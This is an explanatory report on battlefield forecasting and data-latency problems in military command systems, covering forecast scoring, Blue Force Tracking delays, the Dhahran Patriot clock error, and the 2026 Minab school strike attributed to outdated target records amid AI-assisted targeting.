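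This reply is right about many of the reversals, but randomness is not a complete fix. Lucas (1997) showed in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that results can depend heavily on where a modeler adds randomness and how much. Some battlefield thresholds are also real. A truck can ford the river only below a certain depth, and the brigade's column can no longer turn back at the fork after 02:00. A difference of a few centimeters or minutes can completely change a forecast that depends on such a threshold.

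### How far ahead to look

Parunak, Belding and Brueckner (2008), in *Prediction Horizons in Agent Models*, studied how far ahead forecasts stay useful, using a simple model that runs many possible futures for the same unit. Forecasts became more useful as they reached further ahead, but only up to a point, which they call the prediction horizon. They report that forecasts beyond it become misleading. The software can estimate its own horizon as it runs and adjust how far ahead it forecasts.

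This suggests that a display should draw some forecasts further ahead than others. If the reserve is on a road with no turnings for the next 20 minutes, a forecast of its position may hold for that long. Once it reaches a junction, a forecast may be unreliable even five minutes ahead. A single arrow running past the junction to the bridge would hide that drop in reliability.

Forecasting less far ahead also has a drawback. A reliable 20-minute forecast comes too late to help the engineers choose a bridge site, because the bridge takes hours to build. They still have to plan for the whole night, with a wider range of possible futures and less confidence in each.

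### Scoring the forecasts

Experts cannot judge a forecast by how convincing it looks. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes a blind test of CADET, an earlier program that turned a commander's outline into a detailed plan. Nine officers graded its plans at 4.2 out of 10 on average, and human plans at 4.4. CADET filled in stock enemy reactions to each friendly action without looking ahead, yet its plans seemed to anticipate the enemy several moves in advance.

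A better test is to record each forecast before the event and compare it with what happens. For yes-or-no events, the standard measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose the software forecasts whether the enemy reserve will move in each of ten half-hour periods. Warning signs, such as engines starting, appear in four of the periods, and the reserve moves in two of those four. It does not move in the six periods without warning signs. The table compares the software with three other forecasters, counting any probability above 50 percent as a forecast that the reserve will move.

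| Forecaster | Probability with warning signs | Probability without them | Correct yes-or-no answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing changes" | 0% | 0% | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Average rate | 20% | 20% | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| Software | 60% | 10% | 8 of 10 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident software | 100% | 0% | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |

All four get the same number of answers right, so "80 percent accuracy" would not distinguish the software from someone who always says that the reserve will stay put. The Brier score does distinguish them, and it also shows the effect of overconfidence, because the two versions of the software give identical yes-or-no answers and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

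A staff should also check calibration, which means checking whether events forecast at 60 percent happen about 60 percent of the time. This takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone is not enough. If an event happens 20 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 20 percent is perfectly calibrated but never warns anyone.

Location forecasts need to be compared with the assumption that nobody moves, because soldiers spend much of a battle waiting. Insurgents defending a building may stay in it for an hour, and a forecaster who assumes they will stay put will often be right. Ownby and Kott compared RAID's location forecasts with the staff's but did not report how either compared with assuming that every enemy team stayed where it was. RAID may have done much better than that assumption, but the published results don't show whether it did.

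Forecasts of different lengths also need separate scores. The software might beat a forecast of "nothing changes" easily at 10 minutes, narrowly at 30, and not at all at two hours. A single average would hide where the forecasts stop being useful. With separate scores, the staff could find that point and stop displaying forecasts beyond it.

Scoring becomes harder when the commander acts on the forecast. Suppose the software gives a 70 percent chance of an attack on the ford, the brigade moves its guns to cover the ford, and the enemy does not attack. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49, even though the warning may have prevented the attack. One solution is to make a separate forecast for each friendly option, such as "if the guns move" and "if they stay", and score only the forecast for the option the commander chose. Wargames can go further by replaying the same starting position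 with a different choice.

### Newer AI and live opponents

The Air Force's DASH experiments tested much newer software than RAID, but the scores measured the quality of plans. According to USAFWC & Nellis News, the tools in the third experiment accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. The scores did not measure how often an enemy did what a plan expected, so they can't be compared with RAID's location errors or battle scores.

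The 2026 simulations by Huang and colleagues come closer to a live opponent because their defender moved to block the attackers. But that defender was also software, and unlike RAID's human opponents, it could not invent a tactic outside its simulator.

Success at forecasting wars or elections would also be only indirect evidence of how well the software forecasts against a live opponent. A forecaster asked whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month has time to read hundreds of reports, and the forecast rarely affects the outcome. At the river, the software has only minutes and a few incomplete sightings, and the enemy commander responds to what the brigade does. Skill at weighing evidence and stating probabilities honestly should carry over, but knowledge of how this enemy unit moves at night would have to come from another source.

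With current tools, a staff at a training center such as Fort Irwin could record its software's forecasts during a fight against a live opposing force, then score them against the units' true positions. The test should also score the staff's own forecasts and a simple forecast that nothing changes, looking several different lengths of time ahead, while the battle runs continuously. RAID's games tested parts of this two decades ago, but newer software needs to be tested separately.

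## Delay: how old the picture is when the commander sees it

In RAID's 2005 games, play stopped while the commander received a new forecast. A real enemy keeps moving while the software works, so the commander always sees a picture of the past. The picture's age depends partly on latency, the time between an event and when the system's output reflects it.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the enemy reserve turns onto the northern road, which a drone passes over every ten minutes.

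| Stage | What happens | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor revisit | The drone comes back over the road | 5 min on average |
| Processing | Software finds the vehicles in the video and an analyst confirms them | 1 min |
| Transmission | The report crosses the radio and satellite links | 20 s |
| Fusion | Software matches the report to a track | Under 1 s |
| Forecast | Software recalculates the possible futures | 3 min |
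| Display | The screen refreshes | 10 s |
| Reading | An officer notices the change, checks it and tells the commander | 4 min |

The total delay is about thirteen and a half minutes, during which a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 8 km. An instant radio link would save only 20 seconds. A second drone that halved the time between passes would save two and a half minutes on average.

These times are invented, but the pattern was similar in the experiments described earlier, where detection and tracking took less than a second and RAID's forecasts took minutes.

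Recent exercises have mostly produced figures for single stages. In March 2026, Marines sent the flight paths of rocket artillery digitally to Army, Navy and Marine systems, which cut the time needed to clear airspace by up to 80 percent, according to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026). The announcement gives no times in minutes, and 80 percent is the best case. An officer testing NGC2 with the 4th Infantry Division told The Washington Times (2025) that his team had "gone from minutes to, right now, seconds", although the artillery software could not yet calculate every type of mission. Neither figure covers the whole path from a sensor to a commander's decision.

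### Measured delays in Blue Force Tracking

The best public record of delay comes from Blue Force Tracking (BFT), the American network that shows friendly vehicles on a shared map. US forces have used it since 2002 and had it on more than 98,000 platforms by 2018, according to *Army set to modernize Blue Force Tracking network* (Lafontaine, 2018). Friendly vehicles report their own positions, but sensors have to find enemy vehicles first, so delays for enemy vehicles are normally longer.

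The first generation of Blue Force Tracking sent each position by satellite to a ground station and then to an operations center in the United States, which sorted it and sent it back out. The equipment could not send and receive at the same time (Osborn, *Army to upgrade force-tracking system*, 2010). The delay was often as long as five minutes, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017). In that time, a truck at 10 m/s covers 3 km and a helicopter at 60 m/s covers 18 km. The manager of the aviation version admitted in Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system’s next gen comes closer to real time* (2008) that it did not meet the stated requirement, though it had "proved good enough".

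The second generation, BFT2, sent positions straight back from the ground station without the trip to the United States. SatNews (2009) reported a refresh rate of up to once every two seconds. The Army wanted its new display software, Joint Battle Command-Platform (JBC-P), to show each vehicle within 200 m of its true location. A truck at 10 m/s covers 200 m in 20 seconds, so a position more than 20 seconds old could miss that target even if it was exact when sent.

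Field tests were less encouraging. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found the 2011 fault listed in the table below, and its *Joint Battle Command* (2015) covers the two 2014 tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| BFT2, June–July 2011 | Icons froze for 30 seconds to 5 minutes |
| JBC-P, May 2014, vehicles under 5 km apart | 87% of positions from moving vehicles reached other moving vehicles within 8 seconds |
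| JBC-P, May 2014, vehicles over 10 km apart | 65% did |
| JBC-P, October–November 2014 | Icons lagged by 30 minutes to an hour; a software patch cut this to 2–3 minutes in one company |

The long lags appeared after the Army tried to fix a different fault, and the patch delayed images and graphics. According to DOT&E, a further test in June 2015 showed that the Army had corrected the late positions.

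The May 2014 results met the Army's requirement for speed, but some of the positions were wrong. Stationary headquarters appeared to move across the map at up to 200 km/h, and soldiers could see that some vehicles were not where the map showed them. Soldiers then confirmed positions by chat and radio, which took up some of the time the faster network had saved.

Hazard warnings took much longer to arrive than position updates. The Army wanted at least 75 percent of them to reach vehicles in the danger area within 15 seconds, but JBC-P took 12 to 15 minutes to deliver that share. DOT&E thought this delay might be acceptable for a damaged bridge far away, but not for a roadside bomb within 5 km. A truck moving at 10 m/s would travel 7 to 9 km before the warning arrived.

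Many warnings stayed on the map too long because most hazard icons remained until somebody deleted them, and soldiers began to ignore them. According to StrategyPage, users of the first generation had also lost faith in the system after it kept showing roadside bombs that were not there. Stale records can last for years, as the data behind the Minab strike did.

### Age of information

Latency describes how long one report takes. Between reports, the commander's picture keeps getting older, and engineers measure this with the age of information, which is the time since the newest data the receiver holds was generated. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write it as:

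Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Here t is the current time and u(t) is the timestamp on the freshest report received. The age rises by one second every second until a fresher report arrives, then drops to the time that report took to arrive.

If a vehicle reports every T seconds and each report takes D seconds to arrive, the age climbs from D to D + T and then falls back to D:

mean age = D + T/2

peak age = D + T

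If position reports come every 60 seconds with a delay of 20 seconds, the position on the display is 50 seconds old on average and 80 seconds old at most. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s may be up to 800 m from its marker. Software can move the marker forward at the vehicle's last known speed, but the position still becomes more uncertain until the next report.

Cutting the delay to 10 seconds would lower the picture's peak age to 70 seconds, while reporting every 30 seconds would lower it to 50. Reporting more often looks like the better choice, provided the network can carry the extra reports.

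### Why faster reporting can make the picture older

A radio channel can send only so many reports at once, and the rest wait in line. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser analyzed how this waiting affects the age of information, after earlier simulations of cars that broadcast safety messages to each other. They showed that sending reports more often makes the picture fresher up to a point, then makes it older.

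In the simplest case, a sender creates reports at random times, and the channel sends them one by one in the order they were created. The time needed to send each one also varies at random. If λ is the average number of new reports per second and μ is the average number the channel can send per second, the load is ρ = λ/μ, and:

mean age = (1/μ) × [1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)]

The 1/ρ term is large when reports are rare. The last term comes from reports waiting in line, and grows without limit as the load approaches 100 percent. In the table, the channel takes 2 seconds on average to send a report.

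| Load | Average time between new reports | Average time for a report to get through | Mean age of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 s | 2.2 s | 22 s |
| 53% | 3.8 s | 4.3 s | 7 s |
| 90% | 2.2 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| 95% | 2.1 s | 40 s | 40 s |

The commander's picture is freshest when the channel is busy about 53 percent of the time. A load near 100 percent would deliver the most reports, and a load near zero would deliver each report fastest, but either would give the commander an older picture.

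When many vehicles share a channel, a company that doubles its reporting rate adds to the load and can make the positions shown for everyone else older. It may do this in the middle of a fight, when its officers most want to be seen on the map.

The software can avoid much of this by replacing a vehicle's waiting position report when the vehicle creates a new one, since the older report is then obsolete. The mean age at 90 percent load falls from 20 seconds to 5 under this rule, according to Yates and colleagues' formula. Sending reports more often also no longer makes the picture older.

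The rule is safe for position reports but not for all reports. A truck's new position report does not replace its earlier report that a bridge has collapsed. The software should therefore drop a waiting report only if a newer one covers the same fact.

### Late reports and reports in the wrong order

When reports take different routes through a network, a newer one can arrive before an older one. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015) describes earlier work on networks where random delays make some reports obsolete this way.

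Suppose a drone records a vehicle at 00:40 and again at 00:42, and the 00:42 report arrives first. If the software then treated the 00:40 report as current, it would move the vehicle's marker back by 1.2 km and might show the vehicle as having turned around. Each report therefore has to include the time the sensor made it, and the filter has to use that time instead of the arrival time.

The simplest fix is to discard the late report. This keeps the marker in the right place, but the software loses information about the vehicle's speed. Two positions taken two minutes apart, each accurate to 50 m, give the speed to within about 0.6 m/s. With an estimate that accurate, the position would be uncertain by about 350 m after ten minutes without a sighting, instead of the 1,200 m in the earlier tracking example.

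To keep that information, the software can store its past estimates. When the late report arrives, the software goes back to its last estimate before 00:40, applies the late report, and then applies the 00:42 report again. This takes memory and computing power, so engineers usually limit how far back the software can go. They can also use formulas that calculate the late report's effect without reapplying the later reports.

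Late reports can distort the forecast as well. Suppose a video taken at 23:30 shows an empty northern road but doesn't reach the brigade until 00:50. It is weak evidence against an attack that began at 00:30, but software that treated it as current would sharply lower the forecast odds of a northern attack while the reserve was driving up the road.

Time stamps also have to be right. If a drone's clock is one minute slow, software that corrects for a report's age will put a vehicle moving at 10 m/s about 600 m too far ahead.

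### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air defense battery that protected the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar first detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then searched only a window around that point. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count before using it in the prediction. Its 24-bit registers could not hold the result exactly, so the error grew for as long as the system ran.

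| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the window had moved so far that the missile was outside it, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army already had evidence of the fault. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Israeli commanders had collected the data with recorders attached to their Patriots, which American commanders had decided not to use because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, the office warned units about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery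 that long.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not in the battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts can be true if the tape carrying the software took two days to travel within the country. GAO reports that the Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

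The battery could have avoided the failure without the new software by restarting its computer regularly. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 m. The Army could have calculated such a limit on running time from the Israeli data, but did not.

The radar data was fresh, but the clock was off by a third of a second. This error mattered because the Scud was so fast. The same error would misplace a truck moving at 10 m/s by only about 3 m.

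### Losing the connection and rejoining

*Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) notes that hills, jamming and a lack of infrastructure can all cut a unit off. The unit's picture of everyone else then gets older. After 40 minutes, a truck that has kept driving at 10 m/s could be 24 km from its marker.

If two neighboring units share data through a distant server, they can no longer do so when the link to the server fails, even if their radios can still reach each other. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) describes software from the company Ditto that connects radios, phones and drones directly. The Marines' Project Dynamis agreed to evaluate it in July 2026. Marine Corps documents describe tests with "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One found few details on whether any test had cut off the cloud itself.

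A direct network keeps data moving within a group. When the group rejoins the brigade, their pictures may differ, and the software needs rules for combining them.

Positions are the easiest to merge, because the software can keep the newest one if the clocks agree. Deletions are harder. Suppose the brigade deletes a minefield from its map at 00:50 because engineers have cleared it, while a battalion that lost contact at 00:30 still shows it. If the software just combines the two maps, the minefield will reappear on the merged map. To prevent this, the software has to store the deletion and its time, as well as the items still on the map.

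Both groups may also have tracked the same enemy vehicle under different numbers. The combined map would then show two vehicles unless the software compared the positions and movements recorded in the two tracks. If both groups started from the same report before they lost contact, the software must avoid counting that report twice.

When two orders conflict, the software should show both to an officer who can choose between them, because time stamps can't determine which order should stand. If the brigade has promised a ferry to one company and the battalion has promised it to another, keeping the newer entry would cancel the older order without anyone noticing.

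### Forecasts that are out of date on arrival

A forecast starts from a snapshot of the battle, so it leaves out anything that happens during the calculation. Suppose events that would change the forecast happen at random, once every 20 minutes on average. If the calculation takes C minutes, the chance that none happens before it finishes is e^(−C/20).

| Time to calculate the forecast | Chance that it is still current when it appears |
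|---|---|
| 30 minutes (Deep Green's first-year goal) | 22% |
| 3 minutes (Deep Green's final goal) | 86% |
| 10 seconds | 99% |

The forecast also keeps aging on the screen. If the software starts each calculation as soon as the last one ends, a forecast that takes 30 minutes to compute rests on data that is 30 minutes old when it appears and 60 minutes old when the next one replaces it. A forecast that takes longer to compute than the situation stays stable is therefore usually wrong the whole time the commander can see it, even if the model is perfect.

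Faster computing has limited value when other stages cause most of the delay. Cutting the forecast in the river example from three minutes to 10 seconds would reduce the total delay from thirteen and a half minutes to a little under eleven. Most of the remaining delay would come from the drone's route and the time officers take to read the result.

### Recalculating when something happens

Pratt and Franceschini propose letting incoming reports trigger recalculation, but this needs a limit, because software that restarts with each new report may rarely finish a calculation.

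Suppose a forecast takes three minutes, reports arrive at random once a minute on average, and the software restarts the calculation whenever a new report arrives. Only 5 percent of the calculations would finish. According to a formula from Yates and colleagues for this kind of interruption, the data behind the latest finished forecast would be about 20 minutes old on average. If the software instead finished each run and then started again with the newest data, the average age would be four and a half minutes.

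The software should therefore normally let a run finish, and restart only when an event makes the run useless, such as the collapse of a bridge that every future in it depends on.

### Sending the most valuable report first

When a channel is full, the software can rank reports by how likely they are to change a decision. News that the enemy reserve has left the wood should go ahead of a tenth report that a truck is still parked. The Army made a similar distinction in its requirements for JBC-P, which called for a moving vehicle's position to arrive within 8 seconds but allowed 20 minutes for a stationary headquarters.

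A parked truck could go further and report only when it moves. Silence could then mean either that the truck is still parked or that its radio has failed. A short message every few minutes would distinguish the two cases and add little radio traffic.

Ranking by value can also reinforce a wrong forecast. If the software puts the chance of a southern attack at 95 percent, it may send reports from the northern road last, even though they could show that the forecast is wrong. Reserving part of the channel for reports sent on a fixed schedule would limit this risk.

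### Running smaller models near the sensor

A drone or vehicle can analyze raw data on its own computer instead of sending it to a distant server. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* gives the example of a drone that classifies objects in its own video and changes course without waiting for the cloud. Over a 10-megabit-per-second link, a one-gigabyte video takes more than 13 minutes to send. A one-kilobyte message that gives the type and position of the vehicles in the video, and the time, takes less than a millisecond.

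The amount of data usually affects delay more than the distance does. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reports that the Pacific command's second-largest data center is 9,000 miles from its headquarters in Hawaii. A signal in optical fiber covers that distance in less than a tenth of a second, and a truck moves less than a meter in that time. Crowded links and lost connections, however, can add minutes or hours.

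Bala Selvam, the chief technical officer of the Pacific's special operations command, has worked with Amazon's cloud business on small computing centers for battalions, to replace larger ones meant for whole divisions. Originally, most of the AI was to run in Amazon's cloud, over a connection expected to last until a conflict began. Selvam's team later found that smaller models could give troops useful results with much less power and computing. The Army is also moving computers forward. At the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division's commander used a Stryker armored vehicle as the main hub for NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*.

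A local model is not always faster than a remote one. Qwen took 43 seconds per answer on Dantas and colleagues' laptop. If a data center could answer in 5 seconds and the link added 20, the remote model would be faster as long as the link worked.

Local models may also miss more. If a drone's small model misses a vehicle and the drone sends only a list of detections, nobody at headquarters can find the vehicle in the video. A model cut off from the network also has less data, and Defense One reports that Anthropic has argued against using its models in battle partly because they may invent missing information. To catch some of the missed vehicles, a drone could send its detections immediately and store the video. When the link has spare capacity, it could send the clips its model was least sure about, plus a few chosen at random, for a larger model to check.

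## Old records in a fast process: the strike on the Minab school

A drone's report may reach the brigade a few minutes late, but other records on the same map can be years old. They cover things that seldom change, such as the load a bridge can carry or the purpose of a building. Suppose an analyst correctly recorded a building beside the southern road as an enemy barracks ten years ago, and it is now a clinic. The forecasting software would still predict that soldiers will come out of it, and the plan generator might produce a plan to shell it before the column drives past.

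### Why an old record does not look old

When a vehicle goes unseen, tracking software increases the uncertainty of its estimated position every minute. A database entry that reads "barracks" has no such mechanism, so after ten years it looks as certain as on the day somebody typed it in. Live data can even make the entry look newer. If a drone films the building tonight, the map shows the new video with a ten-year-old label on it. The video confirms that the building is still standing, and an officer can easily take it as confirmation of the label too.

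Errors accumulate in a list that nobody updates, even if few buildings change use each year. Suppose such a list starts with 1,000 buildings correctly labeled as military, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of passing into civilian use. About 5 labels will be wrong after one year and about 49 after ten.

Faster processing leaves less time to find outdated records. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new images of a building, 20 analysts on ten-hour shifts can recheck 400 buildings a day. That is enough for 100 targets a day but not for 1,000. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

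### The site and its target record

On that first day, 28 February 2026, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning classes. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

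Anyone can check the satellite images of the site. The Pentagon had not published its investigation when news outlets last reported on it in September, so most of the information about what the American target records contained and who reviewed them comes from unnamed officials.

In 2013, the school building was still part of the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, over the next three years a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers disappeared, and three public entrances opened. The school's walls were blue and pink, with a sports field painted on the asphalt. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school had been easy to find online for years.

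The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labeled the building as part of the base. The Associated Press heard the same from its own sources, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

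The New York Times also reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That would date it to about 2019. The table compares this date with those of the changes at the site, which come from NPR and from a Washington Post analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published.

| Change at the site | When satellite images show it | Visible in an image from 2019? |
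|---|---|---|
| Separate entrances to the school | Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Yes |
| Outdoor play area | By 2017 | Yes |
| Walls around a clinic on the base | 2022, or about 2024 according to NPR | No |

Outdated imagery cannot fully explain the strike on the school, because even a seven-year-old image would have shown the new entrances to anyone who compared it with an older one. That image could not have shown the change at the clinic, which the attack also hit.

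The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the school and, in 2019, recorded the changes in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the database. Senator Tim Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

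Several reviews sound reassuring, but if each reviewer relied on the same label, together they were worth no more than one.

### Warnings and reviews before the strike

The base was a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for such targets. Central Command keeps a list of them, built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare new satellite pictures with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

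Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but not whether it used target vetting.

In July, CNN cited three unnamed sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was years out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, and that analysts could not update everything before the attack. Common Dreams quotes CNN as saying that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders went ahead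 for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war.

If this is right, the software flagged old data, as a designer would want, and commanders could still approve the targets. But the reported warnings were about the age of the intelligence, so a commander who saw hundreds of them would still not have known which building was now a school.

### What the inquiries have found

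The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, published its report on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, rather than being hit by a stray missile or damaged by a strike on the base next door. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026), which quotes the report, says investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and found that missiles hit the school twice. Just Security had earlier counted three hits. The mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, video and weapon fragments for the whole report, which also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters.

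The mission also said the United States had information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The leaks from the American inquiry instead concern an old military label. Both accounts could be true, and a fresh tip about a commander would have made the old label more convincing. The mission had no access to the Pentagon's findings, and its investigators wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

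Counts of the dead differ. The mission gives more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Shalev reports 156 from the local prosecutor and 157 from independent investigators. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities who told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN, but 168 people in all, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

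The Pentagon's investigation has moved slowly. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that a general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April and that Central Command had held them since. The military had also not completed the last of the three usual stages of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. One official told CNN that the investigation had replaced this stage, but another source said the military could have done both at once.

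The delay matters for other targets too. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still ordering strikes in Iran. Those commanders may have been using other records with the same fault.

### Did AI contribute?

The case against AI starts with the number of targets. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, running in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the combined system could list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce new lists within minutes of a damage report. If the school reached the strike list this way, its old label would have looked like part of a new analysis. Just Security argues that AI would not have created the error in that case,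 but may have "laundered it into the strike package".

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, object that public debate has mostly been about whether an AI system mistook a school for a military site. Software can contribute to such a strike without making that mistake, for example by producing targets faster than people can check them. Human reviewers also had more locations to check, as the military added hundreds to its lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post.

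Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human error rather than AI. They say the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base had probably been on a list for years. In their account, analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add them to the database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since a simple internet search could have found the school. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame. The same kind of failure happened long before Maven. Just Security attributes the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to an outdated map.

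Staff shortages may have made such errors more likely. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. By 2017, he could hardly find people for the work. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common.

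The Pentagon has also cut its civilian protection staff. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The cuts left fewer people to catch mistakes, though the public evidence does not link this mistake to a job that was cut.

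The evidence that the error began with people is stronger. The label was already wrong by 2016, a year before Project Maven began, and reviewers had a decade to correct it. Speed on the day of the strike is therefore only a partial explanation, because earlier reviewers were not working under wartime pressure. But CNN's sources said the alerts were bypassed in haste, and software that can process 1,000 targets a day makes it easier for commanders to ask for that many.

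Maven's exact role in the strike remains unknown. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it probably supported this one too, but that alone does not show that it changed the result. The system's logs could show how the building got onto the strike list and whether an officer looking at it in Maven could see how old the label was.

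### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

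These changes would probably have helped at Minab, because the school had a website and visible playgrounds. They also save time. If the software flagged 90 percent of the 49 wrong labels on the list of 1,000 buildings, and 5 percent of the correct ones, analysts would have to look at about 92 buildings. That would take 46 hours of work instead of 500, or a little over two hours for twenty analysts.

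But the software would miss five of the 49, and those five would now look as if they had passed a check. It would probably do worst with schools and clinics that have no website and look ordinary from above.

The reforms also leave two parts of the original failure unfixed. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so when it detects a wrong label, the label stays wrong for every other system that uses those databases. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. When asked about these problems, the DIA, which runs both MIDB and MARS, pointed only to the thoroughness of its analysts.

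Commanders are also free to ignore a flag. CNN's sources described alerts that existed before the strike and did not stop it. An alert that names a school is harder to dismiss than one that only warns that some data is old. It is not publicly known whether the new rules block a strike until somebody resolves the flag.

### How to keep old records from passing as current

Each fact in a record needs its own last-verified date. If the whole entry has a single date, an analyst who corrects the spelling of a town's name can make a ten-year-old label look new. The date should also be that of the evidence, so if a reviewer approves a building in 2025 from a 2019 image, the last-verified date for its use should be 2019.

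Facts also need different expiry dates, because some change much faster than others. If a fact has a small chance h of changing each year, and the staff accepts a chance ε that the record is wrong, the record should expire after about ε/h years. The table uses invented rates of change and an ε of 0.1 percent.

| Fact | Chance of change per year | Expires after about |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a building | 0.01% | 10 years |
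| Load a bridge can carry | 0.1% | 1 year |
| Military or civilian use of a building | 0.5% | 10 weeks |
| Unit inside a building | 50% | 18 hours |

The last row shows why a tip about a commander's location has to be much newer than a map. The acceptable ε should also be smaller when a mistake would kill more people.

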